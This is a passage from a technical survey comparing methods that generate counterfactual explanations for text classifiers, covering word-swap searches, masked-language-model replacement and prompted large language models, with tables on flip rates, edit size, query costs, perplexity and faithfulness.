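The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from testing swaps in combination, because Shapley values also distinguish between candidates at the same position, such as "superb" and "thin". A position score is the same for all 30 candidates at a position. Testing each swap alone would be a better control. For a 60-token review with nine permitted positions, that would take 270 runs, slightly fewer than the Shapley estimates need.

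Pope and Fern also examined why the full method sometimes fails by giving it more computation or removing its filter on positions. The table shows the failure rates:

| Version of CLOSS | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Beam of 100 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| All positions, same $w$ | 6.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
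| All positions, larger $w$ | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

When CLOSS could edit any position and $w$ rose in proportion to the number of extra swaps, failures fell below 1% in every setting, so most of the default version's failures were on texts that had a counterfactual within the 15% limit. Because the default search can miss every counterfactual for a text, it can also return one that isn't the smallest.

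### Going back to earlier candidates

Beam search never returns to a text it has discarded. TIGTEC, the method of Bhan and colleagues, instead stores rejected texts in a priority queue, which puts the most promising text first. The cost function described earlier determines the order by weighing the probability of the target label against how much the meaning has changed.

At each step, TIGTEC takes the first text from the queue and masks each of its four most important tokens in turn. It tests BERT's 50 suggestions for each token, which takes 200 runs of the classifier, and keeps the best four texts per token. Any of these 16 texts that reaches the target label with enough confidence becomes a result, and the others join the queue. If further changes to the leading text don't help, the search can return to an earlier text with fewer changes. It continues until it has found the requested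 number of counterfactuals (three in the main experiments) or reaches its limit.

The cost function doesn't count changed words, which weakens the preference for small edits. A text with three swaps and a target probability of 0.60 will usually be explored before a text with one swap and a probability of 0.50. TIGTEC may therefore return a four-swap solution without trying the two-swap texts built from the one-swap text.

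Requiring a probability of 0.65 can also make edits larger. A text at 0.60 has already flipped the label, but TIGTEC puts it back in the queue for more changes. This makes the final text less likely to be on the border between labels. For the harder task of distinguishing horror films from comedies, Bhan and colleagues lowered the requirement to 0.55.

Bhan and colleagues conclude from their tuning runs that a broader search leads to smaller edits, but the trend is uneven. Masking four tokens per step instead of two reduced the share of text changed from 6.6% to 4.5%, but masking five gave 5.6% and masking six gave 5.1%. Keeping two texts per token instead of one reduced the share from 6.7% to 4.9%, and keeping more than two did not reduce it further. Other settings also varied between these runs, so the results are mainly a reason to avoid the narrowest searches.

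### Searching for how much to mask

MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, and RELITC, by Betti and colleagues, mask a share of the most important tokens all at once instead of adding swaps one at a time. They use binary search to find a small share that still flips the label.

RELITC searches between 0% and 50% for the smallest share of words it can mask and replace to flip the label. It first masks 25% of the words and generates 15 versions of the text. If any version flips the label, it tries 12.5% next, and otherwise it tries 37.5%. Each test halves the remaining range, so after four tests the range is about 3 percentage points wide, or three to four words in a 111-word review.

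Halving the range assumes that if masking one share of the text fails, masking any smaller share would fail too. This is plausible because masking more text lets the language model replace more words, but it isn't guaranteed. The language model draws its words at random, so all 15 versions can fail by chance. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of flipping the label when RELITC masks 12.5% of the text. The chance that all 15 fail is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. The search then moves on to larger shares and never tries 12.5% or less again.

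RELITC also has to mask words in order of importance. If replacing the fourth-ranked word alone would flip the label, RELITC must still mask the three words ranked above it, even if changing them doesn't help. The language model can reduce the number of unnecessary changes by putting an original word back. On Yelp reviews, RELITC masked 17.1% of the tokens on average, but the finished texts differed from the originals by only 12.4%.

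MiCE searches shares up to 55% in the same way. If no version flips the label, it keeps the three texts with the highest target probability and edits them again, for up to three rounds. Each later round tries 15 versions of each of the three texts at each of four shares, which takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 runs each of the classifier and the editing model. Ross and colleagues report an average of about 15 seconds per film review.

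Betti and colleagues timed both methods on 100 texts from each dataset. On Yelp reviews, RELITC averaged 8.8 seconds and MiCE 10.1. On the tweets in CallMe, the averages were 0.5 and 12.1 seconds. Betti and colleagues attribute RELITC's speed to its language model, which has half as many parameters as MiCE's, but that difference seems too small to explain the CallMe result. MiCE's extra search rounds probably account for much of the gap, since RELITC stops after one search even if it fails, and it failed more often on these tweets.

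Which edit is smallest also depends on how a method measures size. *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (Benoit Cea, 2026) extends MiCE to Spanish radiology reports and hate speech. The extended method can select edits by Levenshtein distance, cosine similarity or MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. It may therefore choose an edit that changes more words than necessary if the result reads more like a real radiology report.

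### What the searches cost

Pope and Fern counted how many times each method queried the BERT classifier on short IMDB reviews. They ran BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues' method, without its meaning-preserving filters.

| Method | Average queries, all texts | Average queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, original settings | 52 | 38 |
| HotFlip, improved | 234 | 205 |
| BERT-Attack, no filters | 451 | 262 |
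| CLOSS | 537 | 457 |

The original HotFlip uses few queries partly because it ends unsuccessful searches early. If a review allows nine swaps, a search with a beam of ten ends after about 90 queries. BERT-Attack uses many of its queries on texts where it fails. More than half of CLOSS's queries go to the 300 runs for the Shapley estimates, so its query count falls little on easier inputs. On QNLI with BERT, the improved HotFlip needed 71 queries, while CLOSS still needed 424.

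Query counts are only a rough guide to computing time. A HotFlip query may include a backward pass, which usually takes at least as much computation as a forward pass, while a BERT-Attack query is only a forward pass. CLOSS also uses backward passes when it optimises the embeddings. Query counts also leave out the computation used by the language models that propose words.

The number of forward passes a search needs also depends on the length of the text. Yoo and colleagues compared searches that test every replacement with a real forward pass. Each round of a greedy search tests $T$ replacements for each of $W$ words, and there can be up to $W$ rounds, so the number of passes grows as $W^2T$. A beam of width $b$ multiplies this by $b$. If the search instead ranks the words once and works down the list, the number grows only as $WT$, which is why Yoo and colleagues recommend this method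 for long texts or when time is short.

Wider beams raised the success rate slightly. On Yelp reviews with HowNet synonyms, greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of texts with an average of 3,668 queries. A beam of eight succeeded on 95.6% with an average of 19,810 queries, more than five times as many.

Widening the beam helped CLOSS much more, probably because its beam width sets both how many texts it keeps each round and how many swaps it tries from each one. Increasing the width from 15 to 100 raises the maximum number of tests per round from 225 to 10,000. In the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, every search already tested all the swaps available from each text it kept.

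### Checking for a smaller edit

No method proves that its edit is the smallest, but some checks can show that an edit is too large. Ross and colleagues suggest that an edit is minimal if no smaller subset of its changes would also produce the target label, though their own method doesn't guarantee edits that meet this standard.

This standard is easy to check for a few word swaps. An edit with $k$ changes has $2^k - 2$ smaller, non-empty subsets, so checking three changes takes six runs of the classifier and checking ten takes 1,022. One of Pope and Fern's published counterfactuals may fail the check. It changes "loved this" to "lovedoo", "wonderful production" to "dreadful production", and "is reason enough" to "does reason enough". The change from "is" to "does" looks unnecessary. CLOSS stops as soon as a newly added swap flips the label, so the last swap it added was needed, but an earlier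 one may have become redundant.

An edit that passes this check may still not be the smallest. Both swaps in a pair may be necessary even though a different swap would have flipped the label on its own. With 30 candidates per position, testing each swap individually in a 60-token review takes 1,800 runs, which is feasible for an important case. Testing every pair takes about 1.6 million.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, propose a test that needs no exhaustive search. They give the counterfactual back to the method and ask it to flip the label again. Suppose a method changes text A into text B with two edits, then needs five edits to flip B. The original text A shows that two would have been enough. They call the excess the method's inconsistency:

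$$\text{inc}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; d(x'', x') - d(x', x)\bigr)$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual of $x$, $x''$ is the counterfactual of $x'$, and $d$ is the number of words changed. In one example, MiCE changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", but when it edits the sentence again to flip the label back, it also inserts a stray space.

A positive value means that the return edit was larger than necessary, but a value of zero doesn't show whether either edit was minimal, because both could be too large by the same amount. The test also assumes that the method can undo its own changes. With masked-language-model replacement, the original word may not be among the candidates for the return edit, so that edit can be too large even if the search chose optimally from the candidates it had.

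## How often the methods succeed and how natural their texts are

In 2021, Pope and Fern ran HotFlip and several masked-language-model methods on the same texts and classifiers. They used 1,000 IMDB reviews of at most 100 words and question-and-passage pairs from QNLI. For each task they tested one BERT and one RoBERTa classifier, with accuracies from 90.8% to 97.4%. Each method could change at most 15% of a text's tokens, about nine tokens in an average review.

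Each cell in the table gives the failure rate, the share of tokens changed in successful texts, and the perplexity, in that order. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan) masks the word it replaces, while BERT-Attack (Li and colleagues) leaves it visible. Both ran without their meaning-preserving filters.

| Method | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, improved | 7.1% / 5.1% / 122 | 4.5% / 4.2% / 129 | 3.4% / 4.0% / 125 | 2.1% / 3.8% / 178 |
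| BAE, no filters | 16.6% / 5.7% / 107 | 25.1% / 4.9% / 141 | 6.8% / 4.2% / 104 | 6.0% / 4.1% / 178 |
| BERT-Attack, no filters | 6.3% / 4.4% / 78.2 | 22.2% / 4.7% / 120 | 6.7% / 4.0% / 87.1 | 4.9% / 3.8% / 156 |
| CLOSS | 4.2% / 3.1% / 72.4 | 4.1% / 2.8% / 98.9 | 5.1% / 3.3% / 92.4 | 3.5% / 3.3% / 143 |

HotFlip found a counterfactual for at least 92.9% of texts in every setting and had the lowest failure rate on QNLI. However, its texts were less natural than those of CLOSS, with well higher perplexity throughout. BAE takes its replacement words from a language model, but with the BERT classifiers its perplexity was no lower than HotFlip's, perhaps partly because BAE changed more tokens.

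On IMDB, BAE and BERT-Attack both failed much more often against BERT than against RoBERTa. The main cause is probably not the problem Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected, that BERT's suggestions work poorly against a classifier with the same origins, because TextFooler showed the same pattern with synonyms from a fixed table. It failed on 21.0% of reviews with BERT and 12.7% with RoBERTa. On QNLI, also, BAE and BERT-Attack did slightly better against BERT.

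The results also depend on the 15% limit. When Pope and Fern varied the limit from 10% to 50%, looser limits reduced failures but raised perplexity. CLOSS had the best tradeoff between the two in every comparison except against the RoBERTa classifier on QNLI, where BERT-Attack was about as good.

### What the meaning-preserving filters cost

Pope and Fern ran three attacks with and without their meaning-preserving filters. The third, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet. The table shows the failure rates:

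| Attack, with / without filters | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 69.4% / 16.6% | 67.5% / 25.1% | 34.6% / 6.8% | 33.2% / 6.0% |
| TextFooler | 22.3% / 12.7% | 31.9% / 21.0% | 19.4% / 7.4% | 13.1% / 4.6% |
| PWWS | 14.6% / 12.1% | 14.0% / 11.7% | 22.7% / 16.0% | 14.9% / 8.7% |

On IMDB with RoBERTa, removing the filters eliminated about three quarters of BAE's failures. This helped PWWS less, since it can still propose only synonyms. A study that uses an unmodified attack as its baseline for counterfactuals therefore compares methods with different goals and will make the attack look much weaker than it is.

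Without the filters, the texts were modestly less natural. Perplexity rose by less than 13% in eleven of the twelve comparisons and fell slightly in the other. However, the averages with and without filters may cover different texts. With its filters on, BAE succeeded on only three in ten IMDB reviews, and those were probably the easiest to flip, so part of the rise may come from harder reviews that BAE could flip only without the filters.

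### How readers ranked the texts

Pope and Fern also asked eight people to rank the outputs of CLOSS, BERT-Attack and HotFlip by grammatical correctness. The outputs came from 100 IMDB reviews of at most 50 tokens for which all three methods had flipped the BERT classifier's label within the 15% limit. Two people ranked each set of three texts, with ties allowed, and agreed on 75.4% of pairwise comparisons.

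CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50, where 1 is best. The difference between CLOSS and HotFlip was significant (p < 0.0001). Pope and Fern report no significance test for the small difference between CLOSS and BERT-Attack.

This is good evidence that readers notice when a method ignores context. It also suggests that perplexity differences are a poor guide to how much readers notice. For the same classifier on the full set of IMDB reviews, perplexity was 98.9 for CLOSS, 120 for BERT-Attack and 129 for HotFlip. BERT-Attack's perplexity is much closer to HotFlip's than to CLOSS's, but readers placed BERT-Attack close to CLOSS.

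The ranking covers only reviews that every method could flip, so it leaves out the difficult ones, where a method may use stranger words. BERT-Attack failed to flip more than a fifth of the reviews in the full set.

### A second comparison, with weaker results for HotFlip

McAleese and Keane compared five methods in 2024, using BERT classifiers and 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. One was QNLI and the other was SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. Alongside HotFlip and CLOSS they tested two methods that rewrite the text freely:

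- Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. It can follow an instruction such as "negation", but it doesn't consult the classifier.
- FIZLE, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, prompts a general-purpose language model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo. The simple version asks directly for a counterfactual, and the guided version first asks for the important words.

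Each cell gives the flip rate, then the similarity to the original, then the median perplexity:

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% / 0.86 / 653 | 88% / 0.92 / 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% / 0.75 / 489 | 99% / 0.95 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% / 0.53 / 139 | 39% / 0.69 / 80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, simple prompt | 88% / 0.70 / 277 | 42% / 0.77 / 69 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, guided prompt | 85% / 0.72 / 312 | 26% / 0.85 / 80 |

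On QNLI, HotFlip's failure rate with a BERT classifier rose from 2.1% in 2021 to 12% in McAleese and Keane's test, even though they let it change up to 30% of the tokens instead of 15%. The dataset and the type of classifier were the same, so the most likely cause is the narrower beam, which kept 15 texts per step instead of 100. In 2021, HotFlip's original settings, which used a beam of 10, had a 19.1% failure rate on the same task.

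Text length probably also matters on SST-2. A 30% limit allows three swaps in a ten-token sentence, while the 15% limit allowed about nine in an average IMDB review. A short sentence also has fewer places where a swap could help.

HotFlip and CLOSS differ in more than the source of their replacement words, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much a language model's suggestions help. McAleese and Keane used the version of CLOSS that skips optimising embeddings, but it still estimates Shapley values and searches more widely than HotFlip. With three swaps allowed and a beam of 15, HotFlip tests at most about 45 texts, while CLOSS can run the classifier 300 times to estimate Shapley values and several hundred more times in its search. A fairer test would give both methods the same search and number of classifier runs, and change only the source of the words.

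HotFlip's higher similarity on SST-2 may also partly reflect which sentences each method flipped. CLOSS flipped many that HotFlip could not, and those may have needed larger edits.

Lack of feedback from the classifier seems a more likely cause of the prompted model's poor QNLI results than lack of access to the classifier's gradients, which is the cause McAleese and Keane suggest. In the 2021 results, BAE and BERT-Attack, which don't use gradients either, flipped 94% and 95.1% of QNLI texts for a BERT classifier when run without their filters. They tested many candidates on the classifier, whereas the prompted model wrote its text without testing anything.

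### Small swaps against larger rewrites

MiCE, Ross and colleagues' method, refills whole masked passages with T5. Bhan and colleagues compared it with CLOSS, Polyjuice and their own TIGTEC on the same 1,000 short IMDB reviews that Pope and Fern had used. Their classifier, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, was 90.1% accurate. The perplexity ratio is the edited text's perplexity divided by the original's, so 1 means no change.

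| Method | Success | Text changed | Similarity in meaning | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 1.09 |
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 1.35 |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% | 1.47 |
| TIGTEC, attention scores | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% | 1.25 |
| TIGTEC, SHAP scores | 92.7% | 4.5% | 96.1% | 1.24 |

MiCE almost always succeeded but changed about eight times as much text as CLOSS. TIGTEC seems to offer the best balance, but the comparison favours it. TIGTEC produced three counterfactuals per review, and Bhan and colleagues kept the one closest in meaning to the original, while MiCE and CLOSS produced only one. When they scored all three, the perplexity ratio for TIGTEC's attention version rose to 1.34, about the same as for MiCE. They had also tuned TIGTEC's settings on IMDB. TIGTEC was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it had to flip the label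 by a margin.

The attention version succeeded on 88.4% of 474 synopses in the harder task of telling horror films from comedies. It changed 8.8% of the text, even though the required margin was smaller.

CLOSS and MiCE have similar perplexity ratios, but by a rough calculation each word that CLOSS changes disturbs the text about ten times as much. The logarithm of each ratio measures the extra surprise the edits add per token, about 0.39 for CLOSS and 0.30 for MiCE. Dividing by the share of text changed gives roughly 17 for CLOSS and 1.7 for MiCE. MiCE's editor, T5, can adjust the neighbouring words to suit a new one, but a method that only swaps tokens has to leave them alone.

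Betti and colleagues compared MiCE with RELITC on the four datasets described earlier. RELITC refills masked words with a version of BERT trained on labelled texts. A value of 1 in their fluency ratio again means no change.

| Dataset | Flip rate, RELITC / MiCE | Text changed, RELITC / MiCE | Fluency ratio, RELITC / MiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 94.3% / 99.9% | 12.4% / 23.9% | 1.046 / 1.041 |
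| OLID | 99.8% / 100% | 20.4% / 24.6% | 1.046 / 1.037 |
| Yelp sentences | 97.0% / 100% | 15.0% / 19.0% | 1.556 / 1.383 |
| CallMe | 78.4% / 98.3% | 29.0% / 54.0% | 1.208 / 1.106 |

MiCE flipped more labels on every dataset, and RELITC made smaller edits. The difference is largest on the CallMe tweets, where MiCE changed more than half the text. Such a large edit shows little about which words mattered. RELITC's average edit is smaller partly because the averages exclude failures, and RELITC failed on more than a fifth of these tweets.

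Four annotators compared the two methods blind on 100 of the OLID tweets, with three rating each pair. RELITC's text preserved the content better in 81% of cases and was more fluent in 66%. Agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which Betti and colleagues attribute to the poor grammar of the original tweets.

The annotators judged RELITC's texts more fluent, although MiCE's average fluency score in the table is slightly closer to 1. When the automatic scores are compared tweet by tweet, they agree with the annotators, and RELITC does better in 61% of cases. A few very bad texts probably raised RELITC's average.

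Two of the datasets also include counterfactuals written by people, which flipped the classifier's label in only 76.6% of the Yelp sentences and 75.2% of the CallMe tweets. Automatic methods flip the label more often because they search for whatever changes the classifier's output, while human editors change what a reader would notice.

### What the fluency scores miss

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so the same clumsy swap raises it less in a longer text. Suppose each token has a probability of 1 in 50, which gives a perplexity of 50, and a swap then introduces a word that is 1,000 times less likely. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a ten-token sentence doubles to about 100, but that of a sixty-token review rises only to 56. Dividing by the original text's perplexity doesn't remove the effect of length, because the ratio is 2.0 for the sentence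 and 1.12 for the review.

Length also affects the perplexity of unedited texts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can shift the score a lot. In an example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a short Chinese sentence has a perplexity of 17.21, and putting a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowers the score to 5.85. Text length probably explains much of why every method in McAleese and Keane's study produced texts with higher perplexity on SST-2 than on QNLI.

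Capitalization also affects perplexity. Pope and Fern's BERT classifier reads only lower-case text, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 distinguish capitals. GPT-2 therefore assigns higher perplexity to the lower-case texts, which Pope and Fern give as the reason for the higher perplexities in their BERT results. CLOSS's perplexity of 98.9 with BERT, compared with 72.4 with RoBERTa, doesn't mean that its edits with BERT were worse. GPT-2 is unsuitable for scoring texts in other languages because its training data was English, so *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses a multilingual model.

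A more serious problem for comparing methods is that rewriting can lower a text's perplexity by making it more predictable without making it better, for example by replacing an unusual sentence with a bland one. McAleese and Keane point out that Polyjuice's low perplexity on SST-2 came with the lowest similarity to the originals. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) isolates the effect with a method that converts short biographies into vectors and back into text. Even with the vectors unchanged, the reconstructed biographies had lower perplexity than the originals.

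The score may also favour words proposed by another language model. CLOSS and BERT-Attack choose among words that fit BERT's predictions, and GPT-2 was trained on similar kinds of text, so some agreement between them is likely. The bias is easiest to see when the same model fills the gaps and scores the result. On OLID, ordinary BERT filled the gaps so predictably that the fluency ratio fell to 0.887, which would mean the edited tweets were more natural than the real ones. Betti and colleagues call this a likely artefact of using the same model for both tasks.

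On the Yelp sentences, human edits scored as the least natural, with a fluency ratio of 1.750, compared with 1.383 for MiCE and 1.182 for ordinary BERT. This suggests that the ratio partly measures how closely a text matches the scoring model's predictions. The human ranking from 2021 is therefore important, because it confirms without a language model that HotFlip's texts read worse.

A newer scorer doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that perplexity from Llama 3.1 8B did not track how coherent a model's answers were, because highly repetitive nonsense can be easy to predict. Word swaps rarely produce that much repetition, so this problem matters more for methods that write new text.

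Even an accurate measure of fluency would miss oddities of meaning. In one of Pope and Fern's QNLI examples, CLOSS changes "when was luther's last sermon?" to "when was luther's traveling sermon?" The new question is grammatical, but its meaning is unclear. In another example, CLOSS changes "one of the best columbo episodes ever" to "one of the worst" in a review that praises an episode of the detective series throughout. The new phrase is ordinary English, but the review no longer makes sense because it goes on to call the supporting cast excellent. Pope and Fern's readers judged only grammar, so their ranking wouldn't reflect these problems either.

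### Counterfactuals written by prompted language models

Most recent work asks a large language model to write the whole counterfactual. Often the model is explaining its own decision, so the writer and the classifier are the same. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families in this way. Each model labelled a text, rewrote it with as few changes as possible to get the opposite label, and then labelled the new version. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. With the basic prompt, the flip rates for some of the models were:

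| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1B parameters | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA, 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA, 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all experiments, doubling a model's size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. For Qwen on film reviews, the share of such edits rose from 30% for the smallest model to 59% for the largest.

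The prompt also affected the results. Keeping the original decision in the conversation while the model wrote its counterfactual gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings. Asking the model to list the important words first usually made the edits smaller, but its effect on the flip rate was mixed. On film reviews, it raised the rate from 79.9% to 93.5% for the 8B LLaMA model but lowered it from 94.0% to 82.9% for the 72B Qwen model. In McAleese and Keane's study, GPT-4-Turbo also did worse when asked to identify the important words first.

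These figures aren't directly comparable with those for CLOSS or HotFlip. A model that rewrites a review to fit its own criteria for positive sentiment should usually classify the result as positive, but a separate BERT classifier may respond to quirks that those criteria don't capture.

A high flip rate also doesn't mean that the edit was small. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this exactly by using tasks with few possible inputs. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and level of education whether they earn more than $50,000. Mayne and colleagues had each model label all 1,920 possible combinations, which let them identify the nearest counterfactual for each input.

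When prompted for a counterfactual with no mention of how large the change should be, the seven models flipped their own income predictions 97% of the time on average, but with far larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped every prediction in all three tasks, and when prompted to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house available in 46% of cases. When prompted for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little, and the average flip rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second.

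A word-swapping search avoids this failure because it runs the classifier on each candidate instead of predicting the result. Prompted models can do the same. In *iFlip* (2026), Wang and colleagues run a separate BERT classifier on each text the language model writes. If the label hasn't changed, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. Running the classifier matters because language models can be unreliable judges of whether a label has flipped. In an experiment in *Truth or Twist?* (2025), even the best judge's flip rates differed from people's by an average of about 23%.

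The table compares FIZLE's single prompt with the version of *iFlip* that uses a written critique as feedback. SNLI uses three labels for the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, and the model may edit only one of the two sentences.

| Language model, single prompt / *iFlip* | IMDB | AG's News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5% / 98.4% | 30.8% / 73.5% | 30.5% / 63.8% | 40.4% / 77.0% |
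| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% / 98.0% | 16.4% / 73.2% | 45.4% / 59.6% | 52.4% / 75.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4% / 99.6% | 41.6% / 90.0% | 40.2% / 56.6% | 53.4% / 68.0% |

Most of the improvement on film reviews must come from the first prompt rather than the feedback. Qwen3-32B needed an average of only 0.05 extra attempts per review, so its first attempt nearly always worked, while FIZLE's single prompt worked on 68.4% of reviews. Retries helped more on the harder tasks, but the content of the feedback seems to have mattered less than having another try. When OLMo2-7B edited SNLI premises, pointing it to randomly chosen words gave a flip rate of 67.2%, higher than with any real form of feedback.

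Three people also rated counterfactuals for ten news stories on a six-point scale. *iFlip* averaged 5.13 for overall satisfaction and FIZLE 2.93. The sample is tiny, and FIZLE's many failures to change the topic probably lowered its score.

On film reviews, prompted models now match CLOSS's flip rate. The evidence is less favourable to them on logical relations between sentences. With a BERT classifier, *iFlip*'s best result on SNLI in the main tests was 82.6%, below the 99% that CLOSS reached on QNLI, although the tasks differ and neither study ran both methods on the same texts. GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 42% on QNLI, and the models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments are well behind today's leading models, so their scores are a poor guide to what prompting can achieve now.

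Prompted models still tend to change more of the text. On film reviews, the 72B Qwen model's rewrites had an average normalised edit distance of 0.22 from the originals, while CLOSS changed about 3% of the tokens in IMDB reviews. *iFlip* reached its highest flip rate on news stories, 97.5%, by combining three kinds of feedback, but similarity in meaning to the original story then fell to about 0.46.

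## What a flipped label shows about the classifier

Suppose a search changes "The plot was dull" to "The plot was superb", and the classifier's label changes from negative to positive. A reader might draw three conclusions from this:

- Replacing "dull" with "superb" in this sentence changes the label.
- The word "dull" caused the original negative label.
- The classifier relies on words such as "dull" and "superb" when it labels ordinary reviews.

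Running the classifier on the edited sentence confirms that swapping "dull" for "superb" changes the label, but not that "dull" caused the original label. A classifier that labels every text negative unless it contains "superb" would also label "The plot was clever" negative. In that case, "dull" had no effect on the original label, which flipped only because "superb" was added.

Trying a few neutral words in place of "dull" helps separate the effect of losing "dull" from the effect of gaining "superb". In the earlier invented example, replacing "dull" with "simple" raised the score from −2.0 to −0.9, and replacing it with "superb" raised the score from −2.0 to 1.1. If "simple" is neutral, losing "dull" accounts for 1.1 points of the rise to 1.1, and gaining "superb" accounts for the other 2.0.

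The flip is also only one observation about how the classifier treats ordinary reviews. The original text may have been so close to the boundary between labels that almost any new word would have changed the label, or "superb" may have this effect only in very short texts. Finding out requires testing the same change in many other reviews.

### What "faithful" means

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from how convincing people find an explanation, and they view faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines written descriptions of a model's internal activity, adopts both ideas and proposes crediting a description in proportion to the correct predictions it yields about what the model would do in changed conditions. By this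 standard, a counterfactual is useful if it helps a reader predict how the classifier will label other texts.

Some studies measure faithfulness much more narrowly. Kalyvas and colleagues, who had language models explain their own decisions, define it as the flip rate, which tests only whether the edit changes the label. When they asked models to name the key evidence before editing, more of the edits fell in passages that people had marked as evidence, but the flip rate did not consistently rise. They conclude that the prompt made the explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

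A flip can also be too easy to be informative. Mayne and colleagues argue that the large changes language models make when explaining themselves are at best ineffective explanations, and that self-explanations can at worst mislead people. The models did not try to predict their own response to an edit without being prompted, and prompting them did not significantly improve their explanations.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 until a classifier read it as a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, one looked like an adversarial example, and one was much closer to a real 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7. A valid counterfactual is by definition one that the classifier gives the target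 label, so the label can't show which of the three explains the classifier best.

They propose that a faithful counterfactual should resemble the target class as the classifier has learned it:

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y')$$

If a classifier has learned a distorted version of the digit 7, a faithful counterfactual should be distorted in the same way. One way to measure this is to generate samples of the target class from the classifier itself and compute the counterfactual's average distance from them. The sampling method changes inputs in small continuous steps, so it would need to be adapted for words.

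### The argument for HotFlip

The argument that HotFlip gives more faithful explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a classifier should depend only on that classifier.
2. HotFlip chooses both the position and the new word from the classifier's own gradient, and it considers the whole vocabulary.
3. A search of this kind can find strong responses that nobody would have thought to look for.
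4. HotFlip's counterfactuals are therefore more faithful than those built from another model's suggestions.

HotFlip considers swaps across the whole vocabulary, but it uses the gradient to estimate their effects and runs the classifier on only a few of them. It can therefore miss swaps that would strongly affect the classifier's output, although any flip it confirms is real.

A more serious objection is that an explanation can depend only on the classifier and still be uninformative. The nearly unchanged 9 came from a method that used only the classifier and a penalty on distance. Searching every token for the largest effect tends to produce strange texts, such as the review that ended "I would recommend it to inadequate!", and training did little to make the classifier handle such texts sensibly. Pope and Fern want natural counterfactuals because they aim to understand how classifiers handle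 naturally occurring text.

A defender of HotFlip could reply that one odd word leaves most of a text intact. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this by measuring how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose when words are deleted. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, and 1.1 on MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points, respectively.

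This reply is only partly convincing, because those deletions were not chosen to change the classifier's output. HotFlip picks the token with the largest estimated effect from about 30,000, so the one odd word it inserts is likely to affect the output more than a typical deletion does. The objection also matters less for some uses, such as spam filtering, where developers need to know about strange texts that flip the label because spammers will send them.

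### The argument for language-model replacement

The argument for masked-language-model replacement starts from a different aim, to explain how the classifier treats texts that people write. It also depends on a language model's suggestions fitting their context, so that the edited texts resemble ordinary ones. The suggestions fit better in grammar than in meaning, as the self-contradictory *Columbo* review showed.

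A flip on a text that really is natural seems to show how the classifier would respond to that text in use. But to conclude that the method gives a more faithful picture of the classifier, one must also assume that the candidate list includes the words that matter.

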